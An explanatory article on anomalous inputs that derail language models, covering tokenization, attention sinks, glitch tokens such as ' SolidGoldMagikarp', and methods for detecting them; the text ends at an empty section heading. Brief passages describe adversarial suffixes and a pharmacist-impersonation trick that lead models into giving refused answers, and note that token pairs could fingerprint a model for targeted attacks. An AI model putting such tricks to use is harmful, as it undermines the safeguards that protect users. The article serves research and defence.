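# Anomalous inputs that derail language models: glitch tokens, repetition, attention sinks and adversarial suffixes

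## What is an anomalous input, and how does a model process what it is given?

An anomalous input is text that reliably makes a large language model produce bizarre, looping or unrelated output, although nothing in the text's meaning explains it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's model GPT-5 replied with a word in Malayalam when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". Copying a word is one of the simplest requests, and the same model could translate between languages and write working programs. Other anomalous inputs include one word repeated several hundred times, a message consisting only of three dashes, and apparent gibberish at the end of an ordinary question.

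These failures arise at different points between the user's text and the model's reply, though they look similar from the outside. Every input, harmless or not, goes through the same steps.

### From text to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Each token is a word, a word fragment or a byte, and has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model receives these numbers rather than letters. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to word splitting in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015).

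The method builds its vocabulary by counting. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, adds that pair to the vocabulary as one new symbol, and repeats this for as many rounds as the developer chooses. Sennrich and colleagues supply a toy word list with "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of each word. The first five rounds go like this:

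| Round | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

If several pairs tie, the program picks the one it found first. Eleven starting symbols and five merges make a vocabulary of sixteen. The tokenizer splits new text by replaying the merges in the same order. The word "lowest" is not in the list, but the tokenizer can still split it into two known pieces, "low" and "est·".

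The method also leaves unused entries in the vocabulary. In this word list, every "es" and "est" has been merged into "est·", but both remain as entries. Sennrich and colleagues found a real example in their German and English data, where the fragment "safeguar" had merged into "safeguard" wherever it occurred.

Real vocabularies are much larger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. Both use a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which extends GPT-4o's. OpenAI's public tokenizer tool splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to the technology site Dataconomy (2025).

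Developers usually build the tokenizer before the model and from a different, smaller body of text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace many unwanted behaviours to this separation. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but hardly occur in the text used to train the model.

### Through the network

If "jam" and "is" are one token each, a model receives the unfinished sentence "strawberry jam is" as five tokens. It first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary, and copies out that token's row. In gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two OpenAI models, a row consists of 2,880 numbers. The row for "berry" contains values set by training, not a list of the letters b, e, r, r, y. What the model can do with the token depends on those values and on the weights that process them.

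The row is the starting value of the hidden state, the vector the model holds for one position in the text. A stack of layers (36 in gpt-oss-120b) then updates all five hidden states. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, and each part adds its result to the hidden state.

Attention moves information from one position to another. The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. For every position i, the model multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices and obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. It then computes:

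```
score(i, j)  = q_i · k_j / √d
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 1)) + … + exp(score(i, i))]
output(i)    = W × [weight(i, 1) × v_1 + … + weight(i, i) × v_i]
```

The first line compares the query at position i with the key at position j, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Without the division by √d, the scores would grow large when d is large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave almost no signal to learn from during training. The second line uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights. The third mixes the values according to those weights, and the learned matrix W returns the result to the size of the hidden state. The sums stop at i, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

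One such computation is called an attention head. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b runs 64 heads in parallel, each with its own learned query matrix. The attention formula has no term for the distance between two tokens, so many recent models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes this technique as standard in the models it studied.

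The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one whatever the scores are, which matters for several of the failures. Suppose that at the token "berry" a head gives the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry" the scores 1, 2 and 3. The exponentials are about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and their total is 30.2. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Lowering all three scores by ten would leave these weights unchanged, because only the differences between scores count. A head must therefore distribute its full weight at every position, even when none of the tokens is relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses this constraint to explain the attention sink, a position (usually the first) that collects attention not needed elsewhere.

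OpenAI changed the formula in the gpt-oss models by adding a learned number to the denominator of each head's softmax, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than one.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately and moves nothing between them. In the version of Vaswani and colleagues it computes

```
FFN(x) = max(0, x W1 + b1) W2 + b2
```

The first matrix turns the hidden state x into a longer list of values, one for each "neuron"; in the original model, 512 numbers became 2,048. The max sets negative values to zero. The second matrix then takes a fixed vector for each neuron still above zero, scales each by the neuron's value, and adds them up. Later models vary this part; in gpt-oss-120b, for example, every layer has 128 alternative feed-forward networks, and a small router picks four of them for each token.

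After the last layer, the model uses only the hidden state at the final position, the one for "is", to predict the next token. The output matrix also has one row per vocabulary entry. The model takes the dot product of each row and the final hidden state to get a score for each token, and another softmax turns the 201,088 scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so a strange choice at one step becomes part of the input at every later step.

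Some models use a single matrix for both embedding and output, as Vaswani and colleagues did, and others use two. The model card for gpt-oss lists 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and output together, which matches two separate matrices of 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns each. When the matrices are separate, each token has one vector for input and another for output, and training can shape one well and the other badly.

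### From continuing text to answering it

Pre-training sets all these weights by having the model predict the next token across a very large collection of text (trillions of tokens for gpt-oss). The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions, because questions often follow one another in text such as exam papers.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, feedback on its answers or both. Developers sometimes publish both the base model and the post-trained one. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, did so for every size of its OLMo 2 models, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). For gpt-oss, post-training also taught the model to reason in steps before answering and to use tools such as a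 web browser.

A chat template uses special tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Ordinary text should never produce these tokens. According to a guide from the cloud company Modal, the gpt-oss format uses one token to open a message, a header to name the author, a second token to separate the header from the text, and a third to close the message. Most users never see these markers. OpenAI notes on the page for its formatting package that the service running the model adds them automatically.

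The developer's instructions, the user's message and the opening of the reply form a single sequence of tokens by the time they reach the embedding lookup, and the network continues that sequence as described above. Whether the model answers a message or continues it depends on a few marker tokens and on what post-training has taught the model to do after them.

### Three conditions

The discussion site LessWrong, where much of the early work on the subject appeared, has a short page, *Glitch Tokens*, that defines them as tokens which cause anomalous output. That leaves open what makes an output anomalous. All models make mistakes, and most mistakes are of no interest here. An input is anomalous if it meets three conditions:

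1. The failure recurs when someone sends the same input again.
2. The failure is out of proportion to the difficulty of the request.
3. The meaning of the text does not account for the failure.

A recurring failure need not happen on every attempt, because most services draw tokens at random. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things blog, 2026) describes sending three dashes, with no other instructions, to a model from Anthropic. The model wrote whole unrequested documents in between 7 and 10 of every 12 attempts.

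A token that a model cannot repeat is a much clearer case of an anomalous input than one whose length it gets wrong. Repeating a string is trivial, but counting its characters is reasonably hard for a system that receives token numbers instead of letters.

A practical way to check the third condition is to change the wording, keep the meaning, and see whether the failure remains. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly linked "fort awesome" to a library of icons, but described a game about building forts when the space was missing. A person would read both strings as the same name.

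A hard arithmetic question is not an anomalous input. A model without a calculator may repeatedly fail to multiply two very long numbers, but so would most people. Scores on difficult mathematics also depend on how much working the model does. On the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American contest for strong school students, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest, both without tools. The second condition is not met because the errors track the difficulty of the task.

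A persuasive lie is not an anomalous input either. Suppose a user poses as a hospital pharmacist and gets advice that the model would otherwise refuse to give. The trick may work many times and cause serious harm, but it depends on what the story says, so the same story could also work in other words or in French. It might even fool a human clerk. An adversarial suffix can lead to the same forbidden answer without offering a story to believe, so it counts as an anomalous input.

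A misspelt word usually fails the first condition, because nothing goes wrong. The five merges above split "lowset", a misspelling of "lowest", into "low", "s", "e", "t" and the end mark. The split is clumsier, but every piece is still in the vocabulary. Tang and colleagues cite several studies in which models coped with unusual splits of a text, though some did better than others. Text that breaks off partway is no worse in itself. When Austin's Nerdy Things sent Claude Opus 5 the words "The quick brown fo" 12 times, the model replied each time that the message seemed to be cut off.

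### Five kinds

The documented cases fall into five kinds, which are better separated by the part of the process that goes wrong than by appearance. For instance, the failure of Claude Opus 5 on a prompt of dashes probably doesn't come from a glitch token, although Tang and colleagues classify it as one. When a short instruction told the model that it was chatting with a user, it asked for clarification in all 24 attempts, and such an instruction would be unlikely to fix a defective vector for the dashes. The LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, on a closely related prompt, offers a better explanation, which is that the model reverts to behaving like a base model and continues what it treats as the user's unfinished text.

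Yona and colleagues trace the failure on long runs of one word to the first attention layer, which fails to distinguish the repeated token from the first token of a text. The later layers then treat the repetitions as attention sinks. The table has no row for attention sinks because they are a mechanism rather than an input, and they also operate in ordinary text.

Two of the rows don't list any single component. A loop depends on the whole cycle in which the model's output is fed back as input. A search for an adversarial suffix tests candidates against the complete model, so it can exploit a weakness in any part of it.

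| Kind of input | Typical result | Where the failure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch token | The model cannot repeat or spell the string | Embedding: training hardly touched the token's vector |
| Long run of one repeated word | Departure into unrelated text | First attention layer, which mistakes the run for the start of a text |
| Prompt that starts a loop | The same words or lines without end | The return of each output token as input |
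| Near-empty message | An unrequested document | Chat template: the boundary between message and reply |
| Adversarial suffix | An answer that the model would otherwise refuse or give differently | No single part; the search works on the model as a whole |

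## Why do models fail on glitch tokens?

A model usually fails on a glitch token because the token is in the tokenizer's vocabulary but rarely appeared in the model's training data. The model looks up the token's row in the embedding matrix as usual, but that row contains almost nothing learned in training. This explains the first glitch tokens well, but later cases complicate it. Training clearly changed the embeddings of some tokens that fail, and some pairs of tokens fail even though both tokens are well trained.

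### The first glitch tokens

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes work that Rumbelow and Watkins did in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They studied the embeddings of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and GPT-J, an independent model with the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They used the k-means algorithm to group the embeddings into clusters, then looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre to find out what the tokens in that cluster had in common.

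The clusters mostly made sense, but the tokens nearest their centres often did not. The same few strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Where a token begins with a space, the space is part of it. In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2 model, these strings were among the tokens closest to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary.

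Web searches turned up little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT, which interpreted " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. Further tests with ChatGPT narrowed the candidates to 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The discovery became famous because of the other 133.

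GPT-3 often evaded the request by replying that it couldn't hear the user or couldn't say that. It also substituted unrelated words, such as "dog" for " DevOnline", or spelled out something else, such as "L-o-r-o-w-i-n" for " TheNitromeFan". Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered "You're a jerk". Sometimes one glitch token produced another, as when the Japanese string 龍喚士 produced " Dragonbound". A request for " Dragonbound" always produced the single word "Deity". For reasons nobody has explained, roughly 15% of the replies contained " newcom", an ordinary token that the model could repeat without trouble.

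The replies also varied at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token and the same prompt should therefore give the same answer. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", GPT-3 answered "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". The researchers guessed that rounding errors were responsible. When the top candidates have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny error can change which one is picked.

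The insults probably depended more on that version of GPT-3 than on the tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-J mostly produced blander evasions in response to the same requests, though the largest GPT-2 model sometimes generated claims to be the most powerful being in the world. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins also tried a fairer test. Each prompt contained three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy. The table compares 85 glitch tokens with 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. It also gives the distance from the centroid for one glitch token in each model, along with the average for the whole vocabulary.

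| Model | Glitch tokens copied | Words copied | Nonsense strings copied | Distance of a glitch token | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% | 1.53 (" externalToEVA") | 3.39 |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% | 3.34 ("rawdownload") | 1.84 |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0.06 (" SolidGoldMagikarp") | 1.00 |

GPT-J copied every string in the nonsense column, so a model can repeat a string that is neither familiar nor meaningful. But the tokenizer normally splits a nonsense string into several common tokens, while it encodes " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one rare token.

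### Where the strings came from

SolidGoldMagikarp is the username of a Reddit user who took part in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. Other glitch tokens, including " TheNitromeFan", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida", come from the same forum's list of top contributors. The leader of that list, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The first part of that name, " davidjl", has its own token in GPT-4's vocabulary, and GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

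Byte-pair encoding adds tokens based on frequency alone, regardless of whether the text is worth learning from. A few people who post many thousands of numbers can therefore get their usernames into the vocabulary, as can software that prints the same label over and over. "PsyNetMessage" appears in logs from the game Rocket League, and " guiActiveUnfocused" in files for Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the page source of an online shop. The Japanese for "thirty-one" probably got its token from a mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons, which once had a dungeon sponsored by an ice-cream chain of that name. Some strings, such as "?????-?????-", still have no known source.

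OpenAI has not published the text used to train this tokenizer, so these origins are inferred by matching strings to web pages. The origins of StarCoder2's tokens can be checked directly because the tokenizer data for this family of open code-writing models is public. Land and Bartolo traced several of its under-trained tokens to single documents. One document demonstrated long Java variable names by repeating a run-together version of the Latin filler text "Lorem ipsum". Another, a file of word-game solutions sorted by dialect, was the source of the token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German.

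### What training does to a token it never meets

Developers filter the text they train a model on, and long lists of numbers or log files are natural things to remove. The vocabulary is normally fixed by then, so strings from the removed text keep their entries in it.

At each training step, an algorithm uses a batch of text to compute a gradient for every weight. The gradient shows how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. In simplified form, one training step changes a token's embedding e as follows:

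```
e  ←  e − η·g − η·λ·e
```

Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The last term is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights a little at each step, with strength λ. If the token does not occur in the batch, the model never looks up its row, so g is zero. For a token that never occurs at all, only the decay is left. After n steps,

```
e  =  (1 − η·λ)ⁿ × e₀
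```

where e₀ is the random vector the row started with. Suppose η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. Each step then multiplies the vector by 0.99999, which leaves 37% of its length after 100,000 steps and less than 1% after 500,000. Without weight decay, the vector simply stays at e₀. In both cases the later layers receive a vector that carries no information about the string.

The output matrix behaves differently because the model computes a score for every token at every position, including tokens that never occur. If h is the final hidden state and p the probability the model gives to a token, the gradient for that token's row is:

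```
(p − y) × h
```

The value y is 1 if the token is the correct next one and 0 otherwise. For an absent token y is always 0, so each step moves its row slightly away from h and lowers its future scores. Land and Bartolo point out that all absent tokens get nearly the same updates, so their output rows end up pointing in a similar direction. The model learns to almost never produce these tokens.

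A request to repeat such a token therefore fails because the input row does not identify the string and the output row makes the token almost impossible to choose. The model could still write " Skydragon" in pieces, as "Sky" and "dragon", but only if it could identify the string from the input.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output scores, so training pressure on the output side also shapes the input vectors. This helps explain why the vectors for tokens absent from the training data lie close together, but not why they lie near the centroid in the small model and far from it in the XL version. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the two models may have started from different initial values, but did not settle the question.

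### Evidence for the explanation

The best evidence comes from models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text. For each of many models, Land and Bartolo tested roughly a thousand of the most suspicious tokens and counted those that the model could hardly be made to produce. GPT-J had 200 such tokens and GPT-2 XL had 67, and GPT-J's training text probably differs more than GPT-2 XL's from the text used to build the tokenizer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed cases in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

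The same pattern is clearer with a second tokenizer, the one used by GPT-NeoX. It was built from the Pile, the same text the model was trained on, and only 10 tokens failed. The first OLMo models reused this tokenizer with different training text, and 178 tokens failed in OLMo v1.7. The vocabulary was almost identical, so oddities in the strings themselves can't easily explain the difference.

OLMo's training data is also public, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurred in it. Measures computed from the embeddings alone closely tracked these counts, from tokens absent from the data to the most common ones. This suggests that under-training is a matter of degree, and the failures vary with it.

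*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a catalogue of glitch tokens in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains examples from different points on this scale. The model treats tokens at the empty end, such as "referentziak" and "Kapunoang", as blanks, replacing them with a word that would fit the sentence, a copy of the previous word, or nothing. ChatGPT did much the same in 2023 when a user asked it to repeat "2+5=ertodd" exactly and it answered "2+5=7".

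Models associate other tokens with the contexts in which they appeared. "everydaycalculation" produced the names of similar services, such as "VisualFractions" and "percentcalc". The word "kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, but DeepSeek-V3 sometimes read it as "°C" or "temperature". The catalogue suggests that the Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word in descriptions of climate. In these cases, the embedding apparently encodes the token's topic but not its spelling. A similar association may explain why ChatGPT would repeat " TheNitromeFan" as "182", since numbers surrounded the name on Reddit.

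A glitch token can disrupt more than the model's handling of that one word. DeepSeek's r1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a special token marks where the reasoning ends. The model sometimes processed the glitch token "Nameeee" as that marker, which cut its reasoning short and left it in a confused state.

### Fragments

Many glitch tokens are pieces of ordinary words rather than odd strings from obscure websites. They are left over from merging, like "es" and "est" in the earlier example. Tang and colleagues give the example of "rastructure" in Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tokenizer needs this piece to build "Infrastructure", but the longer token then replaces it. The piece appears on its own only where a typing error or a stray line break has interrupted the word.

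GPT-2's vocabulary contains " practition" as well as " practitioner" and " practitioners". In OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, " practition" occurs as a separate token only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and broken lines.

Token numbers can reveal such fragments because the tokenizer numbers new entries in the order it creates them. " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. The longer string must have been almost as frequent as the shorter one, so " TheNitrome" hardly ever occurred without "Fan" after it.

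Some fragments are common in training text but always follow the same opening letters. DeepSeek-V3 turns "VERTISEMENT" into "ADVERTISEMENT" and "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY", a word that software licences print in capitals. The model has probably learned these tokens well as endings but has almost never seen one at the start of a word, so it supplies the missing letters. The 241 "merely confused" tokens from 2023 include many of this kind.

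### Half a character

Tokenizers that work on bytes can produce even less natural fragments. Computers store most text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters. The merging procedure ignores character boundaries, so a token may contain the last byte of one character and all of the next.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, looked for pairs of incomplete tokens that combine into valid text but would rarely appear together. In one example, the first token holds two bytes of a three-byte character, and the second holds the missing third byte followed by the complete character 能. Together they spell "ट能", a letter from the Devanagari script used for Hindi followed by an East Asian character. The researchers kept only pairs that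 the tokenizer produces when it encodes the combined text, so anyone could trigger the failure by typing or pasting the string.

They also controlled for ordinary under-training. They ranked the tokens in each vocabulary by how well trained their embeddings appeared to be, discarded the lower half, and built up to 100 pairs per model from the rest. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens with almost the same ranks. A pair counted as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it in any of four prompts. They also tested the same strings split at character boundaries before tokenization, so that the model received the same text as different tokens.

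| Model | Pairs of incomplete tokens | Pairs of complete tokens | Incomplete pairs, split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The percentages are failure rates. Four of the five models did better with the new split in the last column, even though it never occurs in normal use and requires the model to copy more tokens, so the string itself did not cause their failures. Jang and colleagues argue that a stray byte has no meaning without its neighbour because it could complete many unrelated characters. On their account, the model learns to rely on the few neighbours that appeared with the byte in training, and an unfamiliar one leaves the token ambiguous.

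Command-R did slightly worse with the new split. Jang and colleagues suspect this is because its vocabulary is about twice as large as those of most of the other models, but they could not confirm it. They also estimated their ranking from embeddings rather than from counts of training text, though the matched pairs make it unlikely that a flaw in the ranking produced the whole effect. For these inputs, the models lacked training on the combination of tokens rather than on either token alone.

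### A harder test in gpt-oss and GPT-5

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 made it possible to test the simple explanation on a much newer vocabulary. The models' embeddings are public, and their tokenizer splits ordinary text the same way GPT-5's does. If the explanation holds, unused tokens should have embedding vectors with a small norm (length).

A group of about 936 tokens fits this, with norms of around 2. It consists almost entirely of reserved special tokens and bytes that UTF-8 never or rarely uses. The vocabulary also contains many phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, which one would expect a developer to filter out, but their norms are near 200. One lottery phrase, 彩娱乐彩票, has a norm of 207.7, not far below the 243.7 of " code", which is one of the highest for any English token. These phrases also lie far from the average embedding, whereas GPT-J's glitch tokens were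 very close to it.

Five OpenAI models (GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models) each tried four times to translate the Chinese tokens with the highest norms and name their language. Of the 49 tokens listed in the results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. All five models failed every attempt on 11 of the tokens, including the lottery phrase above. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases are not hard to translate.

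A correct answer about a token is good evidence that the token occurred in training. The model receives the token as a number that doesn't encode its characters, so it can only have learned the connection between them from text. GPT-5 could therefore translate a token that means "watch explicit videos for free" only because its training data included the phrase.

A model's failure to recognise a phrase is weaker evidence than a short vector that the phrase was absent from training. The 936 short vectors show what happened to rows that training left alone, so training must have moved a row with a norm of 200. Most likely, the training data did contain many of the unrecognised phrases, but too rarely, or in places where their meaning did not help to predict the next word. On a page of spam, for example, advertising phrases follow one another in no particular order. Many training algorithms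 also enlarge the updates to weights that rarely receive a gradient, so a few occurrences could move a vector a long way without making it informative. Nobody has tested this explanation by training a model with and without the phrases.

GPT-5's Malayalam reply to the Abkhaz word for "population" apparently means "people", which also fits this reading. The embedding had evidently acquired roughly the right meaning, but the model could not recover the token's string.

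A more general objection is that an embedding's norm depends on the initial values, the training algorithm and the form of weight decay as well as on how often the token occurs. Inferring from a short vector that a token is unused also assumes separate input and output matrices. The parameter count of gpt-oss supports that assumption, but OpenAI has not described the model's weight decay. Land and Bartolo found three practices among open models, with different effects on the norms of unused tokens. OLMo v1.7 applies decay to all embeddings, and the norms of its unused tokens are close to zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply it only to weights used in the current step, so the norms stay low but clearly above zero. The first version of OLMo applied none, so Land and Bartolo had to rely on the output matrix instead.

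In gpt-oss, a norm near 2 is convincing evidence that a token was undertrained, because the tokens with norms in that range include some that could hardly have been used. A norm near 200 shows only that training changed the token's vector. Finding out whether the model can handle the token requires prompting the model with it.

### What the tokens reveal about training data

Developers rarely disclose their training text, but glitch tokens give outsiders some idea of it. The vocabulary shows which strings were frequent in the tokenizer's text, and the model's answers show which of them were also in the model's training text. In the Chinese test, the tokens that OpenAI's models recognised tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (a rank correlation of 0.448). Some GitHub projects contain spam, and others list phrases for moderators to block. The models could have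 learned the phrases from either kind of project, but a phrase that is common on GitHub may also be common elsewhere.

Under-trained tokens can also reveal mistakes in data preparation. Land and Bartolo found "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly" in the vocabulary of Yi 9B. The stray "n" probably comes from the line-break code "\n", after a program dropped the backslash. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage return characters appear untrained, perhaps because the developers removed them from the training text but not from user input. In Cohere's Command R models, odd tokens containing the English flag came from a public program for processing Wikipedia pages, which converted pictures of flags into emoji.

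The failures can help identify a model. Mistral offered its "medium" model only as an online service, but Land and Bartolo found that it could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2. A leaked early version had already suggested that Mistral built the model on Llama 2 70B. Jang and colleagues warn that improbable pairs could also identify models, because each vocabulary allows different pairs. An attacker could use them to find out which model runs behind an anonymous service and then prepare inputs against it.

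## How are glitch tokens found, and how many are there?

The simplest way to find glitch tokens is to ask a model to repeat every entry in its vocabulary and compare each answer with the original. Willison (2025) describes this check for DeepSeek's 128,000 tokens, with an instruction to repeat the requested string and nothing else. But the method is slow. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested every token of five small open models, which took almost 27 hours per model on average. Most detectors therefore use a faster method to pick out suspicious tokens and test only those.

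Published counts of glitch tokens vary widely, even for the same model. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, they range from 20 to 6,425 out of a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Most of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count as a failure, and little comes from differences between detectors.

### Using the weights alone

Land and Bartolo first turn each token into text and tokenize that text again, which requires only the tokenizer. If the result is a different token, ordinary text can never produce the original one. Over 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models are unreachable for this reason. Land and Bartolo leave such tokens out of the later steps, along with tokens that contain only part of a character, because a program can't easily write test prompts for either.

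They then rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors look. If the model has separate input and output matrices, they use the length of the token's input row:

```
score(t) = ‖E_in[t]‖ = √(x_1² + … + x_d²)
```

Here x_1 to x_d are the numbers in the row for token t. A low score is suspicious because unused tokens tend to have short input rows.

If one matrix serves both purposes, Land and Bartolo compare directions instead of lengths, because the output rows of unused tokens point much the same way. They average the rows of some tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders or bytes that never occur in UTF-8, and measure how far each token's row points away from that average:

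```
u        = average of E_out[r] over the known unused tokens r
score(t) = 1 − (E_out[t] · u) / (‖E_out[t]‖ × ‖u‖)
```

Suppose u is (0.6, −0.8). A token with the row (1.2, −1.6) scores 0, the most suspicious value, because its row points in the same direction as u, even though it is twice as long. A token with the row (0.8, 0.6) scores 1 because its row is at a right angle to u.

Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token a very likely continuation. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

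To see what the 2% limit misses, Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens of OLMo v1.7. They confirmed 191 tokens. Testing only the top 2% (993 tokens) confirmed 175, or about 92% of that total, though their main results list 178. For the other models, they had to test between about 640 and 5,100 tokens.

The limit also caps the count at 2% of the vocabulary. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed, so many more tokens just below the cut-off would probably have failed too. The test can also flag tokens that work normally. For example, the token that opens a text in AI21's Jamba model clearly occurred in training, but only as input, so the model gives it a probability of about one in 100 million at most.

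Outsiders can't read the weights of a closed model, but they can sometimes get its tokenizer. For Claude 2, Land and Bartolo looked for long tokens inside longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum", because the shorter string is probably a leftover fragment. Some of these candidates confused Claude 2.1, but none worked on Claude 3, which appears to have a different tokenizer.

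Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes a score that uses only the output matrix W and doesn't require a list of unused tokens. It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product of three others:

```
W        = U S Vᵀ
score(t) = S_1 × |U[t,1]| + … + S_d × |U[t,d]|
```

The columns of V are directions at right angles to one another. S contains a singular value for each direction, which measures how strongly the matrix extends that way, and U describes how much each token contributes. Multiplying both sides of the first line by V gives WV = US, so each term in the score is the size of the token's row along one direction. The score adds these sizes, which makes it another measure of the row's length. A row with components 3 and −4 has an ordinary length of 5 and a score of 7.

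Miyashita flags every token that scores more than two standard deviations below the average. In gpt-oss-120b the average is 9.95 and the standard deviation is 2.94, so the cut-off is 4.07. The calculation takes minutes on one graphics processor and flags 9,819 tokens, or 4.88% of the vocabulary.

Chinese lottery and gambling phrases are among the lowest, with scores around 0.87. Reserved entries with no text score about 0.63. A search for short input vectors would miss the lottery and gambling phrases because their input vectors are long. The output matrix can evidently help find poorly learned tokens that are hard to find from the input matrix.

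However, Miyashita did not measure how many of the flagged tokens actually fail, or how many failing tokens the score misses. The share of tokens flagged is also not an estimate of how common glitch tokens are, because about 2.3% of values in any bell-shaped distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the average, whether or not anything is wrong with them. The share for Gemma-2-2B was 2.17%, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly single characters and control codes. The lowest-scoring tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B included the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all".

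### Testing clusters of similar tokens

GlitchHunter looks for glitch tokens using both embeddings and behavioural tests. Li, Liu and colleagues developed it in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), after collecting 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models, whose three tokenizers contain 182,517 entries in total. In Llama 2, most of the glitch tokens had embeddings close to one another, much as Rumbelow and Watkins had found in GPT-J, so finding one should help to find others.

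The procedure has four steps:

1. Link every token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding matrix.
2. Divide the resulting network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding tightly connected groups.
3. Test a random 5% of each cluster, and discard the clusters whose sample contains no glitch token.
4. Rebuild the network from the remaining tokens and repeat until no more clusters drop out.

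Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight open models. On average, 99.44% of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens (precision), and it found 63.20% of each model's glitch tokens (recall). They report an average running time of 72 minutes, but the times they list for the eight models average 83 minutes. Testing every token took 365 minutes.

The sampling step helps explain the low recall. Suppose a cluster has 40 tokens, of which four are glitch tokens. A 5% sample contains two tokens, and the chance that both are normal is 36/40 × 35/39, or 81%. If both are normal, GlitchHunter discards the whole cluster. The method works best on dense groups of glitch tokens and easily misses isolated ones.

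### Using the model's internal activity

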